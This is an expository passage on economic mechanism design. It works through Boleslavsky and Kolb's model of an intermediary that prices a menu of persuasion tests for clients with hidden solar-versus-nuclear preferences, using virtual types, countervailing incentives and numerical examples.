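The intermediary can't see clients' types, so if it posted these prices, clients would choose the items meant for others. At a prior of 1/2, the menu lists R* at 1 for a client with θ = 3/2 and at barely more than 0.5 for a client just to the right of neutral. Every right-leaning client would claim to be nearly indifferent and take R* at the lowest price, and left-leaning clients would do the same with L*. Boleslavsky and Kolb call this feigning disinterest. Everyone would pay about 0.5, and the intermediary would lose more than a quarter of its revenue.

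At a prior of 3/10, clients gain by overstating their taste for nuclear, never by understating it. The cheapest item is the R* meant for θ = 3/2, at 0.4. A group with θ = 0.4 prefers solar, but it would claim θ = 3/2 to buy this item, which is worth 0.51 to it and leaves a net gain of 0.11. L* is worth 0.587 to the same group but is priced at about 0.5, for a net gain of about 0.09. Groups with θ below about 0.37 prefer solar strongly enough to buy L*, but would claim to be nearly neutral to get it at a lower price.

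A model has countervailing incentives if a person may want to overstate or understate the same private fact, depending on what that fact is. The term comes from *Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (Sappington and Lewis, 1989), which studies a regulated firm that privately knows its costs. In that model, a firm with a higher unit cost has a lower fixed cost, so a firm that exaggerates its unit cost to get a better price must also claim a lower fixed cost, which reduces its compensation for that cost. *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models* (Aguirre and Beitia, 2014) summarises the result that firms with low unit costs want to overstate them and firms with high unit costs want to understate them. Under the best regulation, a firm with an intermediate unit cost earns no profit, and the regulator treats a range of firms around it alike.

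The client's position is similar. Since θ and 1 − θ always add up to 1, a group that claims to care less about nuclear must also claim to care more about solar. If the test it wants to buy has a positive tilt, clients with lower θ value the test less, so the group gains by posing as one of them. If the tilt is negative, it gains by posing as a client with higher θ.

Aguirre and Beitia offer a way to check for countervailing incentives before solving for any menu. The check is whether, under the contracts that would be best if types were visible, the agent's payoff stops falling with its type and starts rising at some type in the middle of the range. For the client, this means that the tilt of the visible-type menu changes sign there. At a prior of 1/2, the tilt jumps from −0.333 to 0.5 at θ = 1/2. At a prior of 3/10, it goes from −0.867 to −0.1, which is still negative, so under the visible-type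 menu clients would pretend only to be higher types. The intermediary could produce tests with a positive tilt at this prior, such as one that leads to nuclear 12 percent of the time and never to solar, but no client in the example likes them best.

### Rents follow the tilt

By the revelation principle, the menu needs only one test and one price for each type. Let t(θ) be the tilt of the test meant for type θ, and let U(θ) be the rent type θ keeps after paying.

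Take two clients with types θ and θ′, where θ′ is higher. The higher type could buy the item meant for the lower one. It would keep U(θ), plus the difference between what the two clients think that test is worth, which is (θ′ − θ)t(θ). The lower type could likewise buy the item meant for the higher one. Neither is tempted only if

(θ′ − θ)t(θ) ≤ U(θ′) − U(θ) ≤ (θ′ − θ)t(θ′).

The outer terms show that the tilt can't fall as the type rises. If the two types are very close together, the inequalities also force U to change at the rate t(θ). Adding up these small changes gives

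U(θ′) = U(θ) + ∫ t(s) ds, with the integral running from θ to θ′.

These two conditions are also sufficient. If they hold, a client of type θ who buys the item meant for θ′ loses the integral of t(θ′) − t(s) over s from θ to θ′. This loss can't be negative, because the tilt never falls as the type rises.

For instance, suppose the intermediary sells R* at a prior of 1/2 to everyone with θ from 1 to 3/2, and the client at θ = 1 keeps 0.1 after paying. The client at 3/2 can buy the same test at the same price and values it at 0.25 more, so it keeps 0.35. The intermediary can reduce this rent only by raising the price for both clients or by giving those in between a test with a smaller tilt. Once the intermediary has chosen each type's test and how much one type keeps, all the prices are determined.

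Myerson's auction has the same structure, with the bidder's chance of winning in place of the tilt. That chance is never negative, so a bidder's rent never falls as its valuation rises. The tilt can be negative or positive but never decreases, so a client's rent can fall and then rise, but not rise and then fall.

### Virtual types

The intermediary earns what its tests are worth to clients minus the rents that clients keep. Changing the test for one type therefore affects revenue through both what that type will pay and the rents of every type whose rent depends on that test's tilt.

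Suppose the prior is 1/2 and the neutral client keeps nothing. The menu gives L* to everyone below θ = 0.41 and the neutral test to those from 0.41 to 1/2. If the intermediary also moves the clients between 0.40 and 0.41 to the neutral test, it loses about 0.03 on each, because they value that test about 0.03 less than L*. But the tilt of L* over this stretch of types gave every client further left a rent of 0.01 × 0.333, or 0.0033, and the neutral test gives them none, so the intermediary can charge each of them 0.0033 more for L*. There are 40 clients below 0.40 for every client moved, so the intermediary gains about 0.13 per client moved, or about 0.1 after subtracting the loss.

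A single number can account for both effects. Let F(θ) be the share of clients with types below θ, and f(θ) the density of clients at θ. For clients to the left of the one who keeps nothing, the intermediary should act as if it could see their types and extract everything, but with each type replaced by

θ + F(θ)/f(θ).

Economists call this a virtual type. In the running example, F(θ)/f(θ) equals θ, so the virtual type is 2θ and a client at 0.4 counts as one at 0.8. A client at 0.8 values L* at 0.4 and the neutral test at 0.5, and the difference is the gain of 0.1. Clients at 0.4 prefer solar, but the intermediary does best by treating them as if they preferred nuclear, because selling them L* would limit what it can charge every client who wants solar more than they do.

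To the right of the client who keeps nothing, rents build up in the other direction. A larger tilt at θ raises the rent of everyone above θ, whose share is 1 − F(θ), so the virtual type is

θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ).

In the running example this is 2θ − 3/2, so a client at 0.9 counts as a client at 0.3. Loertscher and Muir trace the formula with the minus sign to Myerson's auction, where it is the virtual valuation of a bidder who wants to understate what the good is worth. They trace the one with the plus sign to a procurement auction, where a supplier wants to overstate its costs. A left-leaning client that buys L* is like the supplier. It claims to like nuclear more than it does, so that L* seems less valuable to it.

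Boleslavsky and Kolb assume that both virtual types rise with θ. This holds for the uniform distribution in the running example and for common distributions such as the normal and the exponential, as Aguirre and Beitia note about a closely related condition. If it did not hold, the intermediary would sometimes have to give a range of types the same test to keep the tilt from falling.

### Finding the client who keeps nothing

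Textbook pricing problems become easy at this stage. In Mussa and Rosen's model, a buyer's rent rises with their type, so the lowest type gets no rent and the seller can use the same virtual-type formula for every buyer. The seller then picks the best item for each virtual type separately and checks afterwards that quality never falls as type rises.

The intermediary can't begin this way, because it doesn't know in advance who keeps nothing. At a prior of 1/2, the leftmost client would be worst off if the intermediary sold only R*, and the rightmost would be if it sold only L*. Who is worst off depends on the menu, but the intermediary needs to know who that is to work out the menu. If it requires a client to keep nothing when that client would keep something under the best menu, it rules out the best menu.

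Even if the intermediary correctly guesses that the worst-off client is at θ = 1/2, the textbook method fails near that client. The virtual type is close to 1 just to the left of 1/2, where the best test is R*, and close to −1/2 just to the right, where the best test is L*. The method would therefore sell R* to clients who slightly prefer solar and L* to clients who slightly prefer nuclear. The tilt would fall from 0.5 to −0.333 as θ passed 1/2, so clients would not choose the tests meant for them. They would not even buy, because if the neutral client's rent is zero, the positive tilt just to the left and the negative tilt just to the right make the rent negative on both sides.

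The virtual type drops by 1/f(θ) at the worst-off client, so the drop occurs whatever the distribution of types. Loertscher and Muir stress that in their model, too, the failure comes from buyers' opposed tastes rather than an awkward distribution.

Economists have dealt with this problem in several ways. Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, allowed the value of staying away to vary with a person's type, and found that people in the middle of the range may keep no rent. His method, which Martimort and Stole (2022), in *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models*, extend to less smooth problems, avoids guessing who is worst off. It attaches a cost to every type's participation constraint, which measures how much the principal, the side that writes the contract, would gain if it could relax that constraint slightly. Let γ(θ) be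 the share of the total cost that falls on types below θ. In the client's case the virtual type is then

θ + (F(θ) − γ(θ))/f(θ).

The formula has the plus sign where γ is 0 and the minus sign where γ is 1. γ rises from 0 to 1 only across types that keep nothing, so the virtual type needn't drop all at once. This more general approach requires solving for γ and the rents together. Martimort and Stole describe the older practice as guessing where participation binds, solving on that basis and then confirming the guess, and they note that making the guess can itself be complex.

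Boleslavsky and Kolb prove that the worst-off client is the neutral one in the balanced case and the one with the highest θ in the unbalanced case, when solar is the more likely action. They show in a lemma that any menu that leaves this client with a positive rent earns less than some other menu.

In the balanced case, the best menu leaves the neutral client no rent. Suppose instead that the neutral client keeps a positive rent. Some client must keep nothing, or the intermediary could raise every price. Since rents never rise and then fall, all the clients who keep nothing are on one side of the neutral client, say the right, and the nearest is at θ₁. Rents fall between 1/2 and θ₁, so clients in that range get tests that make solar at least as likely as nuclear. Such a test is worth at most 1/2 to them, so they pay at most 1/2. If the intermediary instead sells them all the neutral test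 at a price of 1/2, they pay at least as much as before, and clients to the right of θ₁ are unaffected. The neutral client now keeps nothing, and the intermediary can raise the price for every left-leaning client by the neutral client's former rent. It earns more, so the original menu wasn't the best one.

In the unbalanced case, suppose rents are zero at some type below the top and rise from there. The clients above that type must then be getting tests that make nuclear likelier than solar. At a prior of 3/10, such bundles fill only a thin triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 0.12) and (0.3, 0.3). In the example, every client above θ = 0 values the corner (0.3, 0.3) most. At θ = 3/2, for instance, it is worth 0.3, while (0, 0.12) is worth 0.18. The intermediary would earn more by selling all these clients the neutral test for 0.3, which leaves them with no rent, including the client at the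 top.

Once the intermediary knows which client is worst off, it can also narrow down the tests to consider for everyone else. From left to right, rents must fall until that client and rise after it. So clients to its left get only tests that make L at least as likely as R, and clients to its right get only tests that make R at least as likely as L. Conversely, if the menu meets these restrictions and the worst-off client's rent is zero, no client's rent is negative, so everyone is willing to buy.

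The intermediary can now solve a simpler problem. For each type separately, it picks the feasible bundle on the permitted side of the diagonal that a client with the corresponding virtual type would value most. Boleslavsky and Kolb call this the relaxed problem because it drops the requirement that the tilt never falls. The relaxed problem still allows every menu that could be best in the original, so if its solution has a tilt that never falls, that solution also solves the original problem.

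The drop in the virtual type at θ = 1/2 no longer causes a problem, because clients just to either side of it get the same neutral test, (0.5, 0.5). Just below 1/2, the virtual type of 1 favours nuclear, but the intermediary can choose only bundles on or below the diagonal, and (0.5, 0.5) is the best of these. Just above 1/2, the virtual type of −1/2 favours solar, but only bundles on or above the diagonal are allowed, and (0.5, 0.5) is again the best. The tilt therefore stays at zero as θ passes 1/2.

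At a prior of 3/10, everyone is to the left of the worst-off client, so the formula with the plus sign applies throughout and there is no drop. The virtual type rises steadily from 0 for the client who wants only solar to 3 for the client at θ = 3/2. No actual client dislikes solar enough to prefer a test with less solar and less nuclear to R*, which would take a θ above 2.5. But the highest virtual types are above 2.5, so the intermediary has a reason to sell the strongest supporters of nuclear something other than R*.

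## The most profitable menu

The intermediary must still find, for each client, the permitted bundle that the client's virtual type would value most. A virtual type v values a bundle at (1 − v)qL + v·qR. On the chart of the feasible set, bundles that v values equally lie on a straight line, and the lines for different values are parallel. The best bundles lie where the highest-valued of these lines touches the permitted part of the feasible set. That part has straight edges, so the line touches it at a corner, or along a whole edge if the two have the same slope.

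The slope of the lines is −(1 − v)/v. At v = 1/4 it is −3, because one extra point of solar makes up for losing three points of nuclear. At v = 1/2 it is −1. At v = 1 the lines are flat, because solar is worth nothing. Above 1, solar does harm and the lines slope upwards. At v = 2 the slope is 1/2, because it takes half a point of nuclear to make up for each extra point of solar. To solve for the menu, the intermediary compares these slopes with those of the feasible set's edges. The set's long side has a slope of −1. In the running example, the limit on R has a slope of 0.6 and the limit on L a slope of 1.25.

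### The balanced case

At a prior of 1/2, the client who keeps nothing is the neutral one, at θ = 1/2. Clients with θ below 1/2 may get only bundles on or below the diagonal, which form a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (0.4, 0), L* and the neutral bundle (0.5, 0.5). For a virtual type between 0 and 1/2, the lines are steeper than the side from L* to the neutral bundle, so the best bundle is L*, at the solar end. For a virtual type between 1/2 and 1, the lines are flatter than that side, so the best bundle is the neutral one. The virtual type of these clients is 2θ, so the intermediary switches from L* to the neutral bundle at θ = 1/4.

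Clients to the right of 1/2 may get only bundles on or above the diagonal, and their virtual type is 2θ − 3/2. For them, the long side runs from the neutral bundle to R*. The intermediary chooses the neutral bundle when the virtual type is below 1/2 and R* when it is above, so it switches to R* at θ = 1. The corners that rule out one risky action, (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.6), would be best only for virtual types below −4 and above 2.5, respectively, and no client who may get either corner has such a virtual type.

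The tilt of the tests is −0.333, then 0, then 0.5 as θ rises. It never falls, so the solution of the relaxed problem also solves the original one. Boleslavsky and Kolb prove that the best menu has this form in every balanced case and that no other menu does as well. In general:

- Clients below a cutoff θ* buy L*, where θ* + F(θ*)/f(θ*) = 1/2.
- Clients above a cutoff θ** buy R*, where θ** − (1 − F(θ**))/f(θ**) = 1/2.
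- Clients between the cutoffs buy the neutral test (1/2, 1/2).

The lower cutoff is always below 1/2 and the upper cutoff is always above it, so some clients on both sides of 1/2 buy the neutral test.

The prices follow from the cutoffs. The neutral test costs 0.50, its value to every client, so no client gains on net from buying it. The client at θ = 1/4 must be indifferent between L* and the neutral test, so L* must cost 0.583, its value to that client. R* costs 0.75, its value to the client at θ = 1.

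| Test | Bundle | Price | Buyers | Share of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L* | (0.667, 0.333) | 0.583 | θ below 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Neutral | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | θ from 1/4 to 1 | 1/2 |
| R* | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.75 | θ above 1 | 1/3 |

The intermediary earns 0.597 per client on average, against 0.694 if it could see types. To check that every client buys the item meant for it, subtract each price from what the test is worth to the client:

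| Net gain from | θ = 0 | θ = 1/4 | θ = 1/2 | θ = 1 | θ = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L* at 0.583 | 0.083 | 0 | −0.083 | −0.25 | −0.417 |
| Neutral at 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R* at 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The net gain from each test is linear in θ, so the clients between these columns choose in the same way. L* is the best choice when θ is below 1/4, and R* is the best when θ is above 1. In between, only the neutral test leaves the client no worse off than staying away.

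### Why a neutral test stops imitation

When the intermediary sells a tilted test, every buyer who values it more than the least eager one does keeps some surplus, and the intermediary must then leave at least as much to clients with more extreme preferences. A neutral test avoids this because every client values it at 0.50, so at that price no one gains by pretending to be a middling client.

In the balanced case, the difficulty comes from clients with θ near 1/2. Boleslavsky and Kolb also consider a simpler model with only two kinds of client, at θ = 0 and θ = 1. At a prior of 1/2, the intermediary can then charge the solar group 0.667 for L* and the nuclear group 0.75 for R*. Neither group wants to switch, because R* is worth only 0.25 to the solar group and L* only 0.333 to the nuclear group. The intermediary therefore captures the full value of the tests without seeing clients' types.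 Clients near θ = 1/2 would pay only about 0.50 for either test, so to serve them the intermediary must either lower both prices or sell them something else.

A seller of ordinary goods can sometimes go further. *Bundling against Learning* (Pernoud and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which a buyer's expected values for two goods add up to 4, whichever good the buyer prefers. The seller offers only the pair, at a price of 4, leaving the buyer no surplus. The research firm could do the same with moderate clients if the regulator could back both solar and nuclear. The pair would be worth (1 − θ) + θ = 1 to every group, which is also the most a moderate could hope for. But the regulator takes only one action, so the firm can offer at best an even chance of each, which is worth half as much.

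Another way to find the prices is to treat the neutral test as a basic product with two optional upgrades. Everyone would buy the basic product at 0.50. Upgrading to L* is worth 1/6 − θ/3, which falls from 0.167 at θ = 0 to zero at θ = 1/2, so left-leaning clients' willingness to pay for it is spread evenly between 0 and 0.167. A monopolist facing such customers maximizes profit by charging half the maximum and selling to half of them, so the upgrade costs 0.083 and clients below 1/4 buy it. Upgrading to R* is worth θ/2 − 1/4, which rises from zero at θ = 1/2 to 0.50 at θ = 3/2. By the same reasoning, the intermediary charges 0.25 for it, and clients above 1 buy it.

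The upgrades also explain why the menu has only three tests for a continuum of clients. A test halfway between the neutral test and L* is half an upgrade. The best cutoff is the same for each half, as it was for the portions of R* when every client wanted nuclear, so the same clients would buy both halves and nobody would buy just one.

The intermediary earns 0.097 less from this menu than it would if it could see types. Clients who buy L* and R* keep half of this difference as rent. The other half is value that nobody gets, because clients from 1/4 to 1 would have preferred L* or R* to the neutral test. The split is equal only because types are evenly spread.

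Jullien's method confirms that the menu is optimal without a guess about which clients are worst off. Let γ be the share of the total multiplier on the participation constraints that falls on types below θ, and let it rise linearly from 0 at θ = 1/4 to 1 at θ = 1. Every client in this range then has a virtual type of 1/2, and a client with that virtual type values all the bundles on the long side equally. The neutral bundle is one of them, so the intermediary can't gain by selling any of these clients a different bundle.

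*Screening with Product Mismatch* (Tan, 2026) applies the same kind of method to a related problem. Each buyer has an ideal version of a product, such as a cloud-computing service that is neither too simple nor too complicated for its needs, and the seller can steer buyers towards versions that fit them less well. As the buyer's type rises, some versions may fit better and others worse, so the worst-off buyer isn't known in advance. Tan finds that the best menu can leave a range of buyers with the same payoff even though they buy different versions. The research firm's middling clients also have the same payoff, zero, but they all buy the same test.

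### The unbalanced case

At a prior of 3/10, only the client at θ = 3/2 keeps no surplus, so the intermediary can use only bundles on or below the diagonal, and the virtual type is 2θ for every θ. The corners of the permitted set are (0, 0), (0.88, 0), L* at (0.933, 0.067), R* at (0.55, 0.45) and a neutral bundle at (0.3, 0.3), which Boleslavsky and Kolb call B.

For virtual types below 1/2, the lines are steeper than the long side, and L* is best as before. Just above 1/2, the best bundle is again at the other end of the long side. That end is now R*, because the permitted set includes the whole side, which the diagonal cut short in the balanced case. The lines have slope (v − 1)/v, and R* stays best until this exceeds 0.6, the slope of the limit on R, which happens at v = 2.5. For higher virtual types, the best bundle is B, at the lower end of the permitted part of that limit. For example,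 the client at θ = 3/2 has a virtual type of 3, which gives R* a value of 0.25 and B a value of 0.30.

The cutoffs are therefore θ = 1/4 and θ = 5/4. The tilt rises from −0.867 to −0.1 to 0, so the relaxed solution is again the true one. In general, the best menu in an unbalanced case that favours solar is:

- L* for clients below the θ* of the balanced case
- R* for clients from θ* to a second cutoff, where θ + F(θ)/f(θ) = (b − a)/(b − 2a)
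- B for clients above the second cutoff, with both probabilities equal to (m − a)/(b − 2a).

If every client's virtual type is below (b − a)/(b − 2a), nobody buys B and the menu has only two tests. This would happen in the running example if all clients were moderates, evenly spread from 0 to 1, because the highest virtual type would be 2, which is below this threshold. The intermediary would then sell R* at 0.45 and L* at 0.642.

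When types range up to 3/2, the intermediary sells B at 0.30, its value to everyone. The client at θ = 5/4 must be indifferent between B and R*, so the price of R* is its value to that client, 0.425. The client at θ = 1/4 would gain 0.525 − 0.425 = 0.10 from buying R*, and must gain the same from L*. Since L* is worth 0.717 to that client, its price is 0.617.

| Test | Bundle | Price | Buyers | Share of clients |
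|---|---|---|---|---|
| L* | (0.933, 0.067) | 0.617 | θ below 1/4 | 1/6 |
| R* | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.425 | θ from 1/4 to 5/4 | 2/3 |
| B | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.30 | θ above 5/4 | 1/6 |

| Net gain from | θ = 0 | θ = 1/4 | θ = 2/5 | θ = 1 | θ = 5/4 | θ = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L* at 0.617 | 0.317 | 0.10 | −0.03 | −0.55 | −0.767 | −0.983 |
| R* at 0.425 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.025 | 0 | −0.025 |
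| B at 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No client prefers an item meant for someone else. The intermediary earns 0.436 per client, but would earn 0.539 if it could see their types. Clients keep two thirds of the difference as rent. The remaining third is lost value, because clients with types from 1/4 to 1/2 or above 5/4 don't get their favourite tests.

The neutral test, which has three posteriors, is weaker here than at a prior of 1/2 because it leaves the regulator at its default 40 percent of the time.

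### Solar supporters who buy the nuclear test

A group at θ = 2/5 prefers solar to nuclear and values L* at 0.587 and R* at 0.51. It still buys R*, the test that makes nuclear as likely as possible, because L* costs 0.617, more than the group values it, and R* costs 0.425.

The intermediary could bring this group back to L* by lowering its price. But to sell L* to every client that prefers it, the intermediary would have to charge the same price, 0.425, for both tests, because the neutral client at θ = 1/2 values L* and R* equally. It would then earn only 0.404 per client. It earns more by charging 0.192 more for L* and selling it to the half of left-leaning clients who care most about solar.

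The other half buy R*, which still leads to solar 55 percent of the time and so is a good second choice for a group that mildly prefers solar. In the balanced case, the corresponding groups buy the neutral test. R* would suit them badly because it leads to solar only 25 percent of the time in that case.

Boleslavsky and Kolb write that they know of no earlier model in which some buyers choose what would be efficient for another buyer while their own efficient item is also on sale. Mussa and Rosen's model seems to fit that description, though, if better quality costs more to make. Suppose buyers' tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and quality q costs q²/2. The efficient quality for a buyer with taste 0.8 is 0.8, but the most profitable menu sells that buyer 0.6, which would be efficient for a buyer with taste 0.6. Quality 0.8 is also on the menu, and the buyer with taste 0.9 buys it. The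 client's case is new because a left-leaning client who buys R* gets the test that does most for the action it likes less. In Mussa and Rosen's model, everyone agrees which quality is better, and some buyers settle for lower quality.

Tan finds a similar mismatch when buyers who need a costlier version also value the product more. The seller always sells the most basic version to some buyers for whom a more advanced one would be efficient, and turns away other buyers whom the basic version would suit better. The seller does this because buyers with more advanced needs will pay more, even for a version that fits them badly.

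### Why the keenest supporters of nuclear get less of it

A group at θ = 3/2 buys B, and the regulator backs nuclear 30 percent of the time. The group at θ = 2/5, which prefers solar, buys R* and gets nuclear 45 percent of the time. As θ rises, the probability of nuclear goes from 7 percent for L* buyers to 45 percent for R* buyers, then down to 30 percent for B buyers, while the probability of solar falls steadily.

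The reason is clearest with the two kinds of client, at θ = 0 and θ = 1, and a prior of 3/10. If the intermediary sells the nuclear group R* at 0.45, the solar group could buy R* too and keep 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. The intermediary must therefore let the solar group keep 0.10 when it buys L*, which lowers the price of L* from 0.933 to 0.833. If the intermediary sells the nuclear group B at 0.30 instead, the solar group would gain nothing by buying B, so it pays the full 0.933 for L*. Switching from R* to B costs the intermediary 0.15 for each nuclear group and earns it 0.10 more from each solar group, so the switch is profitable when more than 60 percent of clients are solar groups.

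With a continuum of types, the calculation concerns R* itself. R* adds 25 points of solar and 15 points of nuclear to B. This addition is worth 0.25 − 0.1θ, which is 0.25 to a group that wants only solar and 0.10 to the group at θ = 3/2. The groups that most favor nuclear value the addition least because most of it is solar. If the intermediary charged 0.10 for it, everyone would buy. If it charges 0.125, it loses the 0.10 it would have earned from each client with θ above 5/4, a sixth of the total, but earns 0.025 more from each of the others. Its profit rises by about 0.004 per client.

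That is a small gain for such a striking result, and the neutral test earns much more in the balanced case:

| Revenue per client | Prior 1/2 | Prior 3/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single test at one price | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Best menu with only L* and R* | 0.522 | 0.432 |
| Best menu | 0.597 | 0.436 |
| Types visible | 0.694 | 0.539 |

The best single test is the neutral one at a prior of 1/2 and R* at a prior of 3/10, and every client buys it in both cases. Adding a neutral test, B, to a menu of L* and R* raises revenue by 14 percent at a prior of 1/2 but by only 1 percent at 3/10. In the second case, an intermediary who left B off the menu would sell R* to the keenest supporters of nuclear for 0.40. Left-leaning clients buying R* matters more, because it allows the intermediary to charge a high price for L*. Without it, revenue would fall from 0.436 to 0.404.

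### Three think tanks

Boleslavsky and Kolb suggest thinking of each test as the work of a separate think tank or consultancy that the intermediary sets up. One always runs L*, another R*, and the third the neutral test. Each charges a fixed fee, and a client hires the one it prefers.

In the balanced case, the groups that want solar most go to the solar think tank, those that want nuclear most go to the nuclear one, and those in between go to the neutral one. The neutral think tank is neutral only in that its studies lead the regulator to choose solar and nuclear equally often. At a prior of 0.4, a study that settled the matter would lead the regulator to choose nuclear 40 percent of the time, and the neutral think tank raises this to 50 percent. The two figures would be equal only at a prior of 1/2. The neutral think tank could then find out the truth and report it, in which case the cheapest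 study on offer would also be the most informative.

At a prior of 3/10, a group's choice of think tank is a poor guide to its preferences. The nuclear think tank has two thirds of all clients, and a quarter of its clients prefer solar. Its studies lead to solar more often than to nuclear. The neutral think tank's clients are the strongest partisans, who all want nuclear so much that they would take delay over solar.

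### What the assumptions do

The menus above rely on two assumptions about clients. The first is that both virtual types rise with θ, so that each cutoff is the single point where a virtual type crosses a critical value. If clients come in clumps, a virtual type can cross the value several times. Suppose the prior is 1/2, half the left-leaning clients are very close to θ = 0, and nearly all the rest are very close to θ = 0.3, with a few stragglers in between. The virtual type is low within each clump, where the density is high, and very high among the stragglers. If the intermediary solved the problem separately for each type, it would sell L* to both clumps and the neutral test to the stragglers. That can't work, because L* is worth more to the stragglers than to the clump at 0.3, so they are willing to buy it whenever that clump is.

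The intermediary has to choose one price for the upgrade from the neutral test to L*. The upgrade is worth 0.167 to the clump at θ = 0 and 0.067 to the clump at θ = 0.3. Charging 0.167 earns about 0.083 per left-leaning client and charging 0.067 earns about 0.067, so the intermediary charges 0.167, and everyone outside the clump at θ = 0 buys the neutral test. Irregular distributions make the cutoffs harder to find, but three tests are still enough, because the argument that the same clients should buy every portion of an upgrade holds for any distribution of types.

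The second assumption requires the range of types to include clients on each side of the neutral one. If clients were evenly spread from 0 to 1/2, nobody would want R* at a prior of 1/2, and the intermediary would sell L* below θ = 1/4 and the neutral test above it. The assumption also excludes clients too extreme to like L* or R* best, meaning those below −4 or above 2.5 in the running example.

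Boleslavsky and Kolb show that including such clients adds tests at the ends of the menu but doesn't otherwise change its form. If types are evenly spread from 0 to 3 and the prior is 1/2, clients below 1/4 still buy L* at 0.583. Clients from 1/4 to 7/4 now buy the neutral test, and those from 7/4 to 11/4 buy R* at 1.125. Clients above 11/4 pay 1.15 for the test that makes nuclear as likely as possible while ruling out solar. They pay slightly more than buyers of R*, although their chance of getting nuclear is 60 percent rather than 75 percent.

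With the same clients and a prior of 3/10, L* and R* have the same prices and buyers as in the earlier example, and clients from 5/4 to 11/4 buy B. Clients above 11/4 pay 0.33 for a test that leads to nuclear 12 percent of the time and otherwise to delay. The top client now keeps a small rent, and only the clients who buy B keep none. The chance of nuclear still falls as enthusiasm for it grows, from 45 percent to 30 and then to 12, but the last group pays mainly to ensure that solar is never chosen.

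## How the menu changes with beliefs, test quality and clients

The menus at priors of 1/2 and 3/10 differ only because the regulator starts from a different belief. Such beliefs often change. For example, if a foreign reactor runs far over budget, everybody becomes less hopeful about nuclear power, and the research firm must decide whether to rewrite its menu.

### A shift in the prior

In the conditions that define the feasible set, the prior m appears only on the right-hand sides, b − m and m − a. A lower prior loosens the limit on L and tightens the limit on R, so the whole set shifts down and to the right, but the slopes of its sides stay the same. The cutoffs between clients depend only on how those slopes compare with the slopes of the lines of equal value. Boleslavsky and Kolb conclude that a change in the prior leaves every cutoff where it was, as long as a balanced case stays balanced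 and an unbalanced case stays unbalanced. The same groups then go to the same think tanks, but the tests and prices change.

If the prior falls from 1/2 to 0.4, which is still balanced, L* leads to solar 80 percent of the time, up from 67 percent, and R* leads to nuclear 60 percent of the time, down from 75 percent. The neutral test still gives even odds. The client at θ = 1/4 determines the price of L*, which rises from 0.583 to 0.65, and the client at θ = 1 determines the price of R*, which falls from 0.75 to 0.60. After paying, a group at θ = 0 keeps 0.15, up from 0.083, and a group at θ = 3/2 keeps 0.10, down from 0.25. The lower prior makes solar easier to argue for, which benefits clients who want solar and hurts those who want nuclear.

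In the unbalanced case, a fall in the prior from 0.3 to 0.275 benefits every client who buys L* or R*, including those who prefer nuclear. A client at θ = 3/4 keeps 0.0875 instead of 0.05, even though R* leads to nuclear 41 percent of the time instead of 45 percent.

The reason is that the price of R* equals its value to a keener supporter of nuclear, the client at θ = 5/4, who is indifferent between R* and the neutral test. R* always leads to one of the two risky actions, so it is worth 1/2 + t(θ − 1/2) to a client, where t is its tilt. The tilt falls from −0.1 to −0.175, which lowers the value of R* by 0.075 for each unit of θ above 1/2. R* is therefore worth 0.019 less to the client at θ = 3/4, but its price falls by 0.056, so this client gains the difference. Left-leaning buyers of R* gain both because the test is worth more to them and because it costs less.

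This depends on the intermediary not seeing clients' types. If clients ran their own tests, all the right-leaning ones would choose R* and lose from the lower prior. Under the menu, the intermediary loses instead, with revenue falling by 0.072 per client. Clients gain 0.039 of that on average, and the rest is lost because the tests are worth less.

| | Prior 1/2 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.275 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
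| Price of L* | 0.583 | 0.650 | 0.694 | 0.617 | 0.558 |
| Price of the neutral test | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Price of R* | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.425 | 0.369 |
| Revenue per client | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.532 | 0.436 | 0.364 |
| Kept by θ = 0 | 0.083 | 0.150 | 0.194 | 0.317 | 0.408 |
| Kept by θ = 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.088 |
| Kept by θ = 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
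| Kept by θ = 3/2 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The balanced case gives way to the unbalanced one at m = b/2, which is 1/3 here. At that prior R* makes nuclear and solar equally likely, so it has become the neutral test. The formula for the unbalanced neutral test, (m − a)/(b − 2a), also gives 1/2 there. The upper cutoff jumps from 1 to 5/4, but the menu doesn't change abruptly, because clients on both sides of the cutoff get the same bundle at the same price. A client at θ = 1.1 is worse off at this prior than at any other.

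As the prior falls, the price of L* rises until the prior reaches 1/3 and then drops, even though L* leads to solar more and more often. Below 1/3, R* keeps getting cheaper and leads to solar more than half the time, so the intermediary has to cut the price of L* to keep its buyers from switching to R*.

When the prior is above 5/8, the case is unbalanced in favour of nuclear. At a prior of 0.65, for example, L* leads to nuclear 53 percent of the time. The two ends swap roles, and the client at θ = 0 gets no surplus. The intermediary sells L* at 0.467 to everyone below θ = 1 and R* at 0.908 to everyone above, so a third of all clients prefer nuclear but buy the test that does most for solar. It sells no neutral test, because that would be worthwhile only for a client with a virtual type below −4, and the lowest virtual type is −3/2.

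### A regulator that is easier or harder to move

The thresholds a and b set the slopes of the two limits, so changing them can change which clients buy which tests. In the balanced case the cutoffs stay the same, because they depend only on the long side of the feasible set, which has a slope of −1 whatever the thresholds are. For example, suppose the prior is 1/2 and the regulator raises the belief it requires before backing nuclear from 2/3 to 3/4. The same clients still buy the same three tests, but R* now leads to nuclear 67 percent of the time, and its price falls from 0.75 to 0.667.

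In the unbalanced case, the cutoff between R* and the neutral test does move. It lies where the virtual type equals (b − a)/(b − 2a). Suppose the prior is again 3/10, but the regulator now backs solar only at beliefs of 0.2 or less, instead of 0.25. The cutoff falls from 5/4 to 7/8, and the share of clients who buy the neutral test rises from 17 to 42 percent.

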